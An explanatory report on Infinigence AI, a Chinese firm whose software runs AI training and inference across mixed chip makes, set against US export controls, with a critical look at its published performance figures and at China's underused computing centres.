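# Infinigence AI and China's use of mixed AI chips under US export controls

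## What is Infinigence AI, and how does its offer answer the US chip controls?

Infinigence AI (无问芯穹) is a Chinese company whose software lets AI models train and run on chips from many makers. These chips are accelerators, built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia or the Ascend series of China's Huawei. Infinigence sells help with both training, which sets a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. It does not make chips or models. It also owns no data centres, according to 智东西's *累计43亿！国内最大AI Infra融资诞生，无问芯穹C轮拿下23亿* (2026), a largely promotional profile from a Chinese technology outlet. It manages computing power that other organisations own, much of it in data centres built for AI, which are known in China as intelligent-computing centres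 (智算中心) and often have backing from a local government or a state company.

Wang Yu, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing who then headed its department of electronic engineering, founded Infinigence AI in May 2023, according to Caixin Global's *Infinigence AI Raises 500 Million Yuan to Expand Heterogeneous Computing Platform* (2025). The chief executive, Xia Lixue, was Wang's doctoral student and later a product manager at Alibaba Cloud. The chief scientist, Dai Guohao, and the chief technology officer, Li Boxun, came from the same department. Since 2008, Wang's laboratory there had been designing AI software and hardware to suit each other.

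Xia described the starting point to the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) in July 2026, in *无问芯穹夏立雪：企业遇到Token「刺客」，让我们决定「开店、建中心」*. In 2023, many Chinese firms were racing to train large models. Nvidia's GPUs were scarce and increasingly expensive, and model developers could not make good use of many Chinese chips. The GPU scarcity was partly worldwide and partly the result of US export controls, which require a licence to supply listed chips, chipmaking tools or related services to China.

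### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes these rules, issued the first version as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). From October 2022, a chip needed a licence for China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and also scored at least 4,800 on a measure of speed. That score is the number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. In the bureau's example, a chip reaches the threshold with 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. Most applications faced a "presumption of denial", which means refusal unless the exporter makes an exceptional case. The bureau's stated aim was to keep advanced computing out of Chinese weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. The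 same rule restricted equipment for making advanced chips inside China.

Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. The controls covered only chips that met both, so Nvidia could still sell any chip that failed to meet one. It released the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips but the same arithmetic speed, according to the lawyers 李, 资 and 高 (2024) in *当交易遇见管制（3）*.

BIS closed that gap a year later. In October 2023 it dropped the test of data links, as it announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, and put two measures in its place:

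- Total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × the trillions of multiply-and-add steps a second × the bits in each step. The 2 is there because one such step counts as two operations, so the scale matches the old one.
- Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with advanced transistors.

A chip is in the strictest tier if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A second tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. For some chips in these tiers, the exporter could notify BIS instead of applying for a licence, and the government then had 25 days to object.

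BIS used the density measure to stop firms from buying many small data-centre chips that would together equal a restricted one, Export Compliance Daily reported. Three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each, for example, add up to 4,800. If each has an area of 250 square millimetres, its density is 6.4 and it needs a licence. A chip with the same performance and an area of 1,100 square millimetres has a density of about 1.5 and is free of control, but it is large and wasteful. BIS therefore had aggregation in mind from 2023, though only of chips that fall under US jurisdiction.

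The 2023 package also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever in the world they take delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Entity List Additions* (2023) added two Chinese designers of accelerators, Moore Threads and Biren, to the Entity List with their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Exports to organisations on the list need a licence, which is usually refused. For these two companies, the requirement also covers foreign goods made with US technology, so a contract manufacturer outside the United States needs BIS's permission before it ships them chips they designed.

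In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software tool, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that advanced accelerators need. It also added 140 entities to the Entity List, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). The rules were meant to impair China's ability to make advanced chips itself, according to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). They further restricted what Infinigence's Chinese suppliers could build, whereas the 2022 and 2023 thresholds had mostly limited what China could buy.

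After that, the limits on what Nvidia could sell to China no longer moved in one direction. Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20, slow enough to pass the 2023 tests. The US government restricted it anyway in April 2025, according to 段, 蒋 and colleagues (2025), in *AI 管制前沿*. By late July sales were resuming. The next chip in dispute was the H200, an improvement on the banned H100. According to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market*, Reuters and other media reported at the end of January 2026 that Chinese regulators had approved H200 purchases by several companies, including the AI developer DeepSeek and TikTok's owner ByteDance, but no official announcement had followed. Such approvals make sense only if Washington was by then open to the sales. Yet a few months later The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China's AI chip industry away from GPUs*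 still named the H20 as the strongest chip Nvidia could sell to China. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and anyone in China planning a data centre faced the same uncertainty.

The other way to use Nvidia hardware was to rent it. 段 and colleagues explain that BIS had long held that a cloud provider is not usually exporting anything when it sells computing time without handing over controlled software or technology. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train on chips it was not allowed to import. In May 2025 BIS warned that a licence may be needed where a provider knows that a model trained for a Chinese customer will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It also told chip exporters that it is a warning sign if a cloud provider cannot confirm that its users are headquartered outside China. In September 2025 段 and colleagues noted that US scrutiny of rented computing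 power did not yet cover AI training in general.

A Chinese data centre that bought what it could in each of these years may well hold two or three generations of Nvidia chips alongside chips from several Chinese makers. Machines with different chips that are linked to run one job form a mixed-chip cluster, which engineers call heterogeneous.

### Many accelerators, and code written for one of them

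When a commenter complained that the 2022 rule had boosted China's own suppliers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) conceded in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the restrictions might give Chinese firms an opening to fill gaps in the market. Ma reported that by early 2026 at least nine Chinese makers had each received orders for more than 10,000 accelerators. They included Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Cambricon, Moore Threads, Enflame and Iluvatar CoreX. Biren and MetaX also sell accelerators.

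These companies did not copy one design. Some build general-purpose GPUs, which handle almost any workload and suit research, where model designs keep changing. Others build chips specialised for AI, which give up flexibility for speed and lower power use on particular tasks. And each maker supplies its own software to drive its own hardware:

| Maker | Accelerators | Kind of chip | Maker's software |
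|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | A100, H100, H20, H200 | General-purpose GPU | CUDA |
| Huawei | Ascend 910C, 950 | Neural processing unit | CANN |
| Moore Threads | MTT S5000 | General-purpose GPU | MUSA |
| Biren | BR106, BR166 | General-purpose GPU | BIRENSUPA |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | Zhenwu M890 | Parallel processing unit | SAIL |

CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, is the difficulty for everyone below the first row, because developers first wrote most AI code for it. An AI program reaches the chip through several layers. The developer writes the model in a framework, a toolkit of standard operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The framework passes each operation to a library, which supplies a kernel, a short program tuned for one kind of chip. A compiler then turns the kernel into instructions that the chip can execute. On Nvidia hardware, CUDA provides the lower layers. On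 another company's chip, the developer's top layer can stay much the same, but everything beneath it changes. If the new library has no kernel for an operation, someone has to write one, and if the kernel is poor, the model runs slowly.

Adapting software to another maker's chips takes time even for strong teams. DeepSeek spent months rewriting its core code for Huawei's CANN, as The Next Web reported. Chipmakers try to reduce this work with compatibility layers that accept code written for another make. Biren Technology advertises this compatibility for its own platform in its share prospectus, *全球發售* (2025). Compatibility lets a program run, but its speed then depends on tuning. Infinigence claims to have raised the performance of more than a dozen Chinese chips by 50% to 200% through better algorithms and compilers, according to TMTPost's *Infinigence Unveils Next-Gen AI Infrastructure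 Suite* (2025). TMTPost gave no baseline for the figure. If it is even roughly right, the chipmakers' own software was leaving much of their hardware's capacity unused.

Smaller chipmakers have the most trouble getting models adapted to their chips. According to industry figures in Biren Technology's prospectus, two suppliers took 94.4% of China's AI chip revenue in 2024, and no other supplier had more than 1%. A model developer has little reason to spend months adapting its models to a chip with such a small market share, and the chip is unlikely to gain share while models run badly on it. A third party could solve this by doing the adaptation once for many customers.

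### The M×N pitch

Infinigence expressed this problem in its founding slogan as M models and N chips. Suppose ten models matter to Chinese customers and eight makes of accelerator are on sale. Fitting each model to each chip separately takes 10 × 8 = 80 pieces of work. With a shared software layer between them, each model and each chip needs only one connection to the layer, for a total of 10 + 8 = 18. Adding a ninth chip then takes one more piece of work instead of ten.

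The saving shrinks once speed matters, because speed depends on how each model is paired with each chip. Suppose, for illustration, that every adaptation takes ten working days, and that with the shared layer each of the 80 pairs still needs two days of tuning. Separate adaptation would take 800 days, while the layer would take 340, made up of 180 days of adaptation and 160 of tuning. But if tuning took eight days a pair, the total would be 820 days and the layer would save nothing. The value of the offer therefore depends on how much work remains after the layer connects a model to a chip. Infinigence says it can adapt a new chip in two working days and has cut the cost of adapting Chinese chips by more than 70%. 智东西 reports both figures but doesn't say how well a model must run on a chip before the company counts it as adapted.

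A second doubt is whether N, the number of kinds of chip, will stay large. Morgan Stanley expected Huawei to take 62% of the domestic accelerator market in 2026 and Cambricon 14%, according to The Next Web. On that forecast, a model developer who adapts to both companies' chips reaches about three quarters of the market and may not need the rest. Xia replied in the 雷峰网 interview that fragmentation will last, and that a company able to optimise for 16 kinds of chip will have no trouble if only five survive. That is surely true of the engineering, but a shared layer is worth less commercially when it saves less work. With ten models, it cuts 160 adaptations to 26 if there are 16 kinds of chip, but only 50 to 15 if there are five.

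Xia calls it a misconception that whoever designs a chip also gets the most out of it. He points out that Microsoft did not write all the software for Windows, and says a chip designer's job ends with the chip, its "instruction manual" and the development tools. He admits that system tuning cannot rescue a chip designed for algorithms the market does not want. Chipmakers also gain nothing from software that makes it easy for customers to switch to a rival, which is why Infinigence advertises its neutrality. But Infinigence's position is not secure. Chen (2026) reported in *From Single Cards to Full Systems* that T-Head opened the source code of its own software stack in July 2026. This makes T-Head's chips easier for Infinigence to tune, but it also makes it easier for customers to tune them without Infinigence.

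### From mixed training to selling tokens

The company has described its business in a new way almost every year. In 2024 it drew attention for mixed training, using six makes of chip to train a model of 70 billion parameters. Four were Chinese (Huawei, Iluvatar, MetaX and Moore Threads) and two were American (Nvidia and AMD). In July 2025 it launched three products, which China Daily's *Infinigence AI launches full-scale AI efficiency enhancement plan* (2025) called "three boxes": a cloud service, a platform for running computing centres, and software for individual devices. According to TMTPost, the cloud service is intended for 100,000 GPUs, the platform for clusters of several thousand, and the device software for a single chip. Xia compared the goal at the time to a water tap, with computing power that anyone can turn on (Ma, 2025, *Seamless application of computing power*).

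By then the money was moving to inference. Models read and write text in tokens, which are pieces of words, and providers charge by the token. Infinigence began to call itself a "token factory" because it takes in computing power from assorted chips and sells tokens from other companies' models. Xia compares the business to an oil refinery. This suits a mixed stock of hardware, since customers don't need to know which chip produced their tokens. *China's Infinigence AI Raises USD102.9 Million in New Funding Round* (Xu, 2026) reports that the company raised more than 700 million yuan in May 2026 and earmarked it for its mixed-chip technology and for more computing power behind the token business. Infinigence told 雷峰网 that daily token traffic on its platform grew fortyfold between December 2025 and July 2026, and that it had cut the cost of inference to a tenth within a year, but it published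 no absolute figures for either.

The July 2026 plan's slogan translates roughly as "shop in front, factory behind, one centre". The centre gathers and schedules scattered computing power, and the company says its system for training across sites reaches more than 37,000 petaflops. (A petaflop is one quadrillion arithmetic operations a second; Chinese sources write "P".) The factory turns computing power into tokens. The shop sells finished services to particular industries, with early projects in video games, law firms and electricity supply. Xia said the company added the shop in response to customers, whose token bills kept growing while they could not tell what the tokens had achieved. He said the core technology has stayed the same since 2023 and only the description has changed. That is fair for the mixing of chips, but a company that makes its money from cheap tokens depends less on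 training across different chips than its early publicity suggested.

### How far is this an answer to the controls?

Xia rarely describes Infinigence's offer as an answer to US export controls. They never come up in his long interview with 雷峰网, where he explains the variety of chips as a fact of the Chinese market, adds that hardware abroad is fragmented too, and talks throughout about cost and efficiency. In 2025 he told TMTPost that the bottleneck was "fragmentation in compute infrastructure". When asked about the return of the H20, he said he expected short-term fluctuations but little lasting effect, because the chip was not at the leading edge. The product fits this commercial framing, since it supports Nvidia and AMD chips alongside Chinese ones. But a company that hopes to keep working with American hardware and stay off the Entity List has good reason not to advertise itself as a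 way around US rules, so Xia's silence about the controls is weak evidence about his motives.

Other sources are more direct. An investor's profile, *Infinigence AI*, credits the company's growth partly to Chinese policies of "computing power localization" and "infrastructure self-reliance". TMTPost placed it within China's effort to end its dependence on foreign hardware. 智东西 compared it with Fireworks AI, Baseten and Together AI, American companies in the same business that run mainly on Nvidia chips, and said that making different chips work together is necessary in China but a side issue abroad. The export controls are a large part of the reason for that difference, even where sources don't mention them. Although the controls did not create every Chinese chipmaker, they stopped Chinese companies from standardising on the best Nvidia hardware, so someone has to make the alternatives usable.

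How usable Chinese chips are depends on the job. In July 2025 Xia said that training still depended heavily on Nvidia hardware while inference was moving quickly to Chinese accelerators, TMTPost reported. He said customers often started on foreign chips and Infinigence then helped them switch. His admission about training is useful because it runs against his commercial interest, but it is well over a year old, and he did not return to the comparison in the 2026 interview. The best sign of change since then comes from the delivery platform Meituan, which released LongCat-2.0, a trillion-parameter model, in late June 2026. Meituan said it had trained the model from scratch on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, according to the news aggregator Feedbagel's *China trains trillion-parameter AI model on domestic chips, challenging Nvidia's training monopoly*. If Meituan's account is right, Xia's statement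 no longer holds for every Chinese developer. This does not show that mixing chips made the difference, since a buyer who can get 50,000 accelerators of one make has no need to mix them.

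## How does its software make different chips work as one, and how well?

*HETHUB* (2024), by Xu, Huang and colleagues, describes Infinigence's method for mixed training. The company's engineers wrote it with Tsinghua, two other universities and the research institute of China Mobile, a state-owned telecom operator. The paper begins with a buyer who has 500 Nvidia H100s, 400 Huawei accelerators and 700 from AMD, and wants to train a model that needs 900 H100s. No single stock is large enough, so the run has to use all three. The system is more than two years old and Infinigence has presumably changed much of it since, but the paper gives set-ups and measurements, which the company's later announcements mostly leave out.

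### Which split can cross between makers

A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so engineers divide the work in three ways and usually combine them:

- In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process different text. After each step they average their gradients, the corrections to the model's parameters.
- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic inside each layer and exchange partial results many times as the text passes through the model.
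- In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its output to the group that holds the next ones.

HETHUB uses all three, but only pipeline parallelism crosses from one make of chip to another, because the links between different types of server are slow. In the test cluster, servers of the same type had 200 gigabits a second between them, while servers of different types had 25 and achieved 18 to 20 in practice.

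Little data has to cross a stage boundary. Xu and colleagues give the amount as B × L × H × 2, where B is the number of text sequences, L is their length in tokens and H is the number of values that represent each token. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 2, H is 8,192, so one sequence of 4,096 tokens comes to about 67 megabytes, if the 2 stands for the two bytes of a 16-bit number. Sending that takes 21 milliseconds at 25 gigabits a second and under 3 milliseconds at 200. Tensor parallelism would send a similar amount several times in each of the model's 80 layers. Data parallelism would send gradients for all 70 billion parameters at every step, or 140 gigabytes for each copy of the model, though this would be spread across many links.

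Each maker's communication library works only with its own chips, so sending even the small amount of data that crosses a stage boundary requires a shared library. HETHUB's library offers two routes. On the first, the accelerator copies its data to the ordinary processor (CPU) in its server, that CPU sends it over the network to the CPU in the other server, and the second CPU copies it to the accelerator there. This works with almost any chip, since every accelerator can exchange data with its server's CPU, but the two extra copies take time. On the second route, data goes directly from one accelerator to the other over the faster InfiniBand network, but each chipmaker has to adapt its software to the library's common data types and commands.

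Infinigence's claim to adapt a new chip in two working days is plausible if the goal is to get the chip into a cluster through the CPU, a route Xu and colleagues call quick. The direct route depends on the chip maker's cooperation and may well take longer. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) arrived at the same two routes at another company, Zettabyte AI. As *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* describes, they first forwarded data through the CPU for compatibility, then added direct transfer for speed.

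### Giving faster chips more layers

A pipeline runs only as fast as its slowest stage. If every stage has eight layers and one group of chips is half as fast as the others, the others are idle much of the time. HETHUB therefore gives faster chips more layers.

Two programs, a performance predictor and a planner, work out how to divide the work among the chips. The predictor first runs parts of the model on a small cluster and records how long each layer takes on each type of chip, how much memory the chip has and how fast the links are. It then estimates the time per step and peak memory use of any proposed division on the full cluster. The planner proposes divisions by cutting the layers into unequal stages, splitting the data equally among servers of one type within each stage, and splitting the arithmetic equally among the chips within each server. It keeps the division with the lowest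 predicted time. These rules limit the search, which would otherwise be impractical because the number of possible divisions grows exponentially with the number of layers.

The largest cluster that Xu and colleagues describe in detail had 128 AMD accelerators and 640 of a type they call only "A". When they trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on it, they measured 412 milliseconds with unequal stages and 507 with equal ones, a saving of 19%. It isn't clear what these times cover. At its reported throughput, the cluster would process roughly 38,000 tokens in 412 milliseconds, which is very few for a full training step on 768 chips, so the 19% saving is probably more informative than the times.

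Three other tests compared equal and unequal stages by model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. MFU was 9.4% to 10.3% higher with unequal stages. But the equal split had ten stages of eight layers and the unequal one had twelve stages of six or seven, so some of the gain may come from the number of stages.

### What 97.49% measures

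The paper's headline result is that the mixed cluster reached "up to 97.49% of the theoretical upper bound performance". Xu and colleagues calculated that upper bound by measuring the MFU of each type of chip in its own cluster, then averaging the results, weighted by the number of chips of each type. The 97.49% is the mixed cluster's MFU divided by this average, so it is not a percentage of the chips' peak speed.

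| Mixed cluster | Servers | MFU of each type alone | Expected average | MFU when mixed | Share of expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and "A" | 2 | 56.4% and 45.3% | 50.85% | 49.60% | 97.54% |
| AMD and "B" | 2 | 38.9% and 28.8% | 33.85% | 31.50% | 93.05% |
| AMD and "C" | 120 | 38.9% and 35.3% | 35.90% | 35.00% | 97.49% |

The headline figure of 97.49% comes from the last row. With one AMD chip to every five of type C, the expected average is (38.9 + 5 × 35.3) / 6 = 35.9%. The mixed cluster reached 35.0%, and 35.0 / 35.9 is 97.49%. The chips ran at about a third of their peak speed, and mixing them made them about 2.5% slower than they would have been separately.

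A third of peak is normal for Chinese chips. In June 2026, a Shenzhen team reached an MFU of 34.9% while continuing to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on a cluster of about a thousand Huawei Ascend 910C chips, according to 快科技's *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* (2026). The models and chips differ too much for a close comparison, but both results are far below 97%.

The simple average is slightly wrong as an upper bound, because a chip with a higher peak speed should count for more. Type C is probably Huawei's Ascend, because the paper says it uses a communication library called HCCL, which BestHub's *How Multi‑Chip Heterogeneous Clusters Power Next‑Gen Large Model Training* lists as the Ascend library. If so, weighting by the peak speeds that Xu and colleagues quote elsewhere for AMD and Huawei chips (383 and 320 trillion operations a second) raises the expected average from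 35.9% to 36.0% and lowers the result to about 97.2%. The correction is small here but would be larger for chips with very different speeds.

The abstract also gives the 97.49% figure right after a sentence about the 768-chip cluster of AMD and type A chips, so a reader naturally connects the two. But the body of the paper gives that figure for the 120-server cluster of AMD and type C chips. The 768-chip series peaked at 91.75% of the expected throughput. Alone, an AMD chip achieved 93.81 trillion operations a second and a type A chip 48.08 trillion. With one AMD chip for every five type A chips, the average should be 55.7 trillion per chip, and the mix reached 51.11 trillion.

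Even the 91.75% figure overstates how much a cluster gains from adding spare chips. At those rates, the 640 type A chips alone would deliver about 30,800 trillion operations a second and the 128 AMD chips alone about 12,000. Together they delivered about 39,250, so the AMD chips added about 8,450, nearly 30% less than they could have delivered on their own. Adding them is still worthwhile if they would otherwise sit idle, but it may not be if they could do another job.

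All these figures measure speed. Xu and colleagues list three obstacles to mixed training (communication, the division of work, and accuracy) and address only the first two. Accuracy is a problem because different chips round numbers differently and may add them in a different order. Each difference is tiny, but training repeats the calculation many thousands of times, so the differences might add up and make the final model worse than one trained on a uniform cluster. The paper doesn't compare the resulting models, so it doesn't show whether a long mixed run would produce an equally good model.

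### The "4+2" run

The figure better known in the press is 97.6%. According to 智东西, Infinigence reached this "computing power utilisation" (算力利用率) in its "4+2" run, the 2024 training of a 70-billion-parameter model on chips from six makers. Ma also gave 97.6% as the "computing utilization rate" of a thousand-chip platform.

The 97.6% is very likely the same kind of ratio as HETHUB's 97.49% and 97.54%, since it is so close to them and is for the same size of model in the same year. It is almost certainly not a share of peak speed (MFU), because 97.6% would be extraordinary. The best MFU in HETHUB for any chip, mixed or not, was Nvidia's 56.4%. Huawei's own simulations put MFU in clusters of 100,000 accelerators often below 30%, because chips spend over 40% of the training time communicating, according to 智东西's *一文看懂昇腾超节点* (2026). That article calls MFU 算力利用率, the same Chinese term used for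 the 97.6%, so a Chinese reader can easily mistake the figure for MFU.

It is also doubtful that six makes of chip ever worked on one model at once, and neither 智东西 nor Ma says they did. The platform debuted publicly at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, according to Shine's *Chinese AI firm to raise 500m yuan in latest financing round*, which described it as a software layer for combining chips from AMD, Huawei and Nvidia. HETHUB claims support for "six combinations" of accelerators, and every mixed run in it pairs two types. Infinigence most likely showed its software working on six makes in various pairs. The published results do not cover three or more makes in one pipeline, which would be harder because there would be more slow boundaries to cross and more speeds to balance.

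### Balancing the data instead of the layers

Other groups have since gone further with mixed clusters. *H2* (2025) addressed training across more than 1,000 chips of several kinds, and noted that most earlier methods had only combined generations of one company's chips, such as Nvidia's P100 and V100. Combining those is easier because they share a communication library.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) challenge HETHUB's approach most directly in *ETH*, a study led from the University of Macau. They argue that assigning layers to chips in proportion to their speed works badly. More layers need more memory, and faster chips often don't have more. Huawei's Ascend 910B2, for example, is 1.2 times as fast as the 910B3 but has the same 64 gigabytes. Layers are also too coarse to balance the load finely. If each stage of a model has five layers, moving one changes a stage's load by 20%. On mixed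 Ascend clusters, two earlier systems that balance by layers, HexiScale and Metis, left up to 32% of the computing power idle, and the problem grew with model size.

ETH instead builds several complete pipelines, which may use different mixes of chips, and gives the faster ones more of the training text. A training step normally includes hundreds or thousands of text sequences, so the text can be divided finely among the pipelines. Giving a pipeline more text increases its running time but not its memory use. ETH trained models of up to 175 billion parameters, the largest on 1,024 accelerators. It was 1.36 to 2 times as fast as HexiScale and 1.2 to 1.84 times as fast as Metis.

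HETHUB also balances by layers and divides the data equally, so the criticism should apply to it too, although Yu and colleagues did not test it. With six or seven layers to a stage, moving one layer changes the load by about 15%. But ETH's results don't transfer directly to Infinigence's problem. Yu and colleagues mixed three versions of the Ascend 910B and, in a separate test, two Nvidia GPUs, but never put two makers' chips in one cluster. Their pipelines also combine gradients across different types of chip at the end of each step, while HETHUB keeps that traffic within one make. They had 100 gigabits a second between types. HETHUB has 25, and the data passes through the CPU, so much of their method's advantage could disappear there.

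ETH's accuracy results are somewhat reassuring. Over 2,000 steps of training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the loss (the measure of a model's prediction errors) differed by only about 0.1% between the methods, and the loss curves from mixed and uniform clusters were consistent. But again, the chips came from one maker, so their arithmetic was probably more alike than that of, for example, a Huawei and an AMD chip.

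Both papers also tested only models that use every parameter for every token. Many of the largest models are now mixtures of experts, which send each token through a small part of the network. Yu and colleagues say their planner would need new cost models to handle that. Infinigence claims progress with these models. 智东西 reports that it trains trillion-parameter mixtures of experts with 41% to 75% higher throughput than mainstream open-source frameworks, but doesn't name the frameworks or the chips.

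### Training across 4,000 kilometres

By 2026 Infinigence was advertising a different kind of mixing, between data centres. Xia announced three results in July, as 凤凰网科技's *无问芯穹发布Agentic Infra“前店后厂一中心”战略布局 涵盖三大体系* (2026) reported:

- With the state-owned operator China Telecom, the company trained a model jointly on clusters in Hami, in Xinjiang, and Shenzhen, more than 4,000 kilometres apart, and "joint training performance" rose by 165%.
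- It trained a model of nearly 10 billion parameters on four GPU clusters of different generations and types, with a gain of 41%.
- It combined a customer's private cluster with a public cloud, with a gain of 68%.

The announcement gave no baseline for any of these figures, and their meaning depends on it. A gain of 165% means 2.65 times the performance. If the comparison is with one site working alone, the second site must have been much larger, because two equal sites could at best double the output. If it is with a simpler way of training across the same two sites, the figure mainly shows how much the distance slowed the simpler method. Four equal clusters should deliver up to four times the output of one, a gain of 300%, so a 41% gain over a single cluster would be poor. Either the clusters were very unequal or the comparison was with another method on the same four.

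Links between distant sites are even slower than the slow links in HETHUB. Light takes about 20 milliseconds to travel through 4,000 kilometres of glass fibre, so every exchange that waits for a reply over that distance takes at least 40 milliseconds. A technical note, *multicluster training*, explains that such runs need communication patterns that work around the large gap between links inside a cluster and links between clusters. It adds that Nvidia has been building support for several data centres into its communication library. Training across sites is therefore not just a Chinese response to chip shortages.

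Reinforcement learning suits long distances better. In this kind of training, a model generates many answers, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the model's parameters to favour the better ones. Distant sites can generate answers on their own and need only a fresh copy of the parameters from time to time. Infinigence told 雷峰网 that it had run reinforcement learning across sites for a week without interruption and aims to extend the method to more than 100,000 accelerators. It did not say how many accelerators the week-long run used.

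China Telecom, Infinigence's partner in the Hami run, trained its own large model using only Ascend 910C accelerators. The model, Xing4.1-Preview, has 285 billion parameters and was trained on 8,192 of the chips, and China Telecom published a 32-page technical report on the methods, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). HETHUB's tests used 768 chips, less than a tenth as many. One company's choice proves little about what mixing can do, but it fits the pattern of Meituan's LongCat-2.0.

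### Inference in three stages

Mixing chips is easier in inference, because the chips don't have to finish every step together. Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, which depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory. Many providers already run the two phases on separate groups of chips. This arrangement suits a mixed stock, since one make of chip may be better for prefill and another for decode.

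Splitting the phases requires transferring data between them. Prefill produces intermediate results, called the KV cache, that decode needs. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, each prompt token adds about a third of a megabyte to the cache, so a 4,000-token prompt produces 1.3 gigabytes. The user waits about 0.05 seconds for the transfer at 200 gigabits a second, or 0.4 seconds at 25.

Infinigence's answer, also announced in July 2026, adds a "relay decode" stage between prefill and "main decode". According to 雷峰网, the design transfers the cache between clusters while other work is running. Judging by the name, the relay chips start generating output before the cache has fully reached the main decode cluster. TechNode's *AI infrastructure provider Infinigence AI raises RMB 2.3 billion in Series C* (2026) reports the company's claim that this cut the delay before the first token by 51.5%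 and the cost per token by 37.5%. That cost reduction would mean 1.6 times as many tokens for the same money.

The baseline is presumably the usual two-stage design, since Infinigence presents the new one as a replacement for it. The company has not said whether the two-stage system ran on the same chips, or which model and prompt lengths it used. Prompt length matters a great deal because the gain comes from hiding a transfer that grows with the prompt. Xia told 雷峰网 that the team was still extending the method to larger clusters and more kinds of chip, and that he expected the figures to improve. But each new make of chip brings another cache format and another set of links to support, so the figures could just as well get worse.

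## How is the company tied to state priorities and China's computing centres?

Infinigence owns no data centres, so it depends on those owned by others. In China, many of the owners are local governments and state companies, which have built intelligent-computing centres faster than they have found customers for them.

### Who built the centres, and with which chips

In 2021 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planner, launched a plan to link the country's computing resources into one network, according to *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a brief from the German research institute MERICS. The "Eastern Data, Western Computing" project followed a year later, to build data centres in the west, where power is cheap, and send them work from the east. It has eight hubs and ten data-centre clusters, according to Hanso's *More than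 Meets the AI* (2025). By March 2023 more than 30 cities were building or planning an intelligent-computing centre.

*Tech war* (Che, 2024) reported that local governments, state telecom operators and private investors all paid for the computing centres. In procurement documents, Reuters found state investment of 2.4 billion yuan in 2023, 24.7 billion in 2024 and 12.4 billion in roughly the first half of 2025, most of that last sum in Xinjiang (report carried by the Malay Mail, 2025). Announced budgets are far bigger. *警惕算力泡沫* (虎嗅网, 2026) puts 128 projects from the first quarter of 2025 alone at more than 430 billion yuan. That figure covers the full planned cost of projects from all kinds of investor, and some of them will never open. Reuters counted over 100 cancellations in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

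Construction continued regardless, and at least 150 centres were complete by the end of 2024, according to TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*. By June 2026, more than 500 were in use and almost another 400 were planned or under construction, according to National Data Administration figures in 虎嗅网's *全国500座智算中心* (2026).

Che reported that many government-backed projects had "tacit orders" to prefer domestic chips. China Mobile's centre in Harbin runs on 18,000 Chinese GPUs. Jixi, a coal-mining city in the same province, signed a 14-billion-yuan deal for a centre with only Chinese suppliers, including the chipmaker Enflame. Hangzhou's public centre uses Huawei's Ascend chips and serves more than 500 local companies and universities, according to 中国电子报 (2025), an electronics industry newspaper. Each place made its own choice, so the country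 now has hundreds of sites with different hardware and software.

### How much of the capacity is idle

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, published the most precise estimate of how much the centres are used. In 2025 they offered about 3.8 billion card-hours (one accelerator for one hour), and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%. Inspur, a server maker, puts average use at about 30%. Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, gets the same figure by multiplying two factors: the chips run at 60% of the speed they should and carry 50% of the load they could.

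These figures measure different things, although 虎嗅网 treats them as confirming one another. The 36.8% is the share of chip time that customers used, while Zhang's 30% also accounts for how well the chips ran. If chips were in use 36.8% of the time and ran at 60% of their proper speed, the result would be only 22%.

By Zhang's formula, if better software raised the speed factor from 0.6 to 0.9 but brought in no new customers, overall use would rise from 30% to 45%, and half the capacity would still have no work.

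A more dramatic claim, that up to 80% of Chinese data centres stand idle, spread in 2026 from a JPMorgan report. 虎嗅网's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) objects that this figure lumps AI centres together with ordinary web hosting, cloud computing and supercomputers. It also points out that the industry uses "utilisation" in at least five ways, from the share of racks that hold any equipment to the share of capacity that earns money. Shortfalls on these measures can compound. At one centre in western China with about a thousand accelerators, the racks were less than half full and the installed servers less than 30% used, so under 15% of the planned capacity was in use. The centre cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

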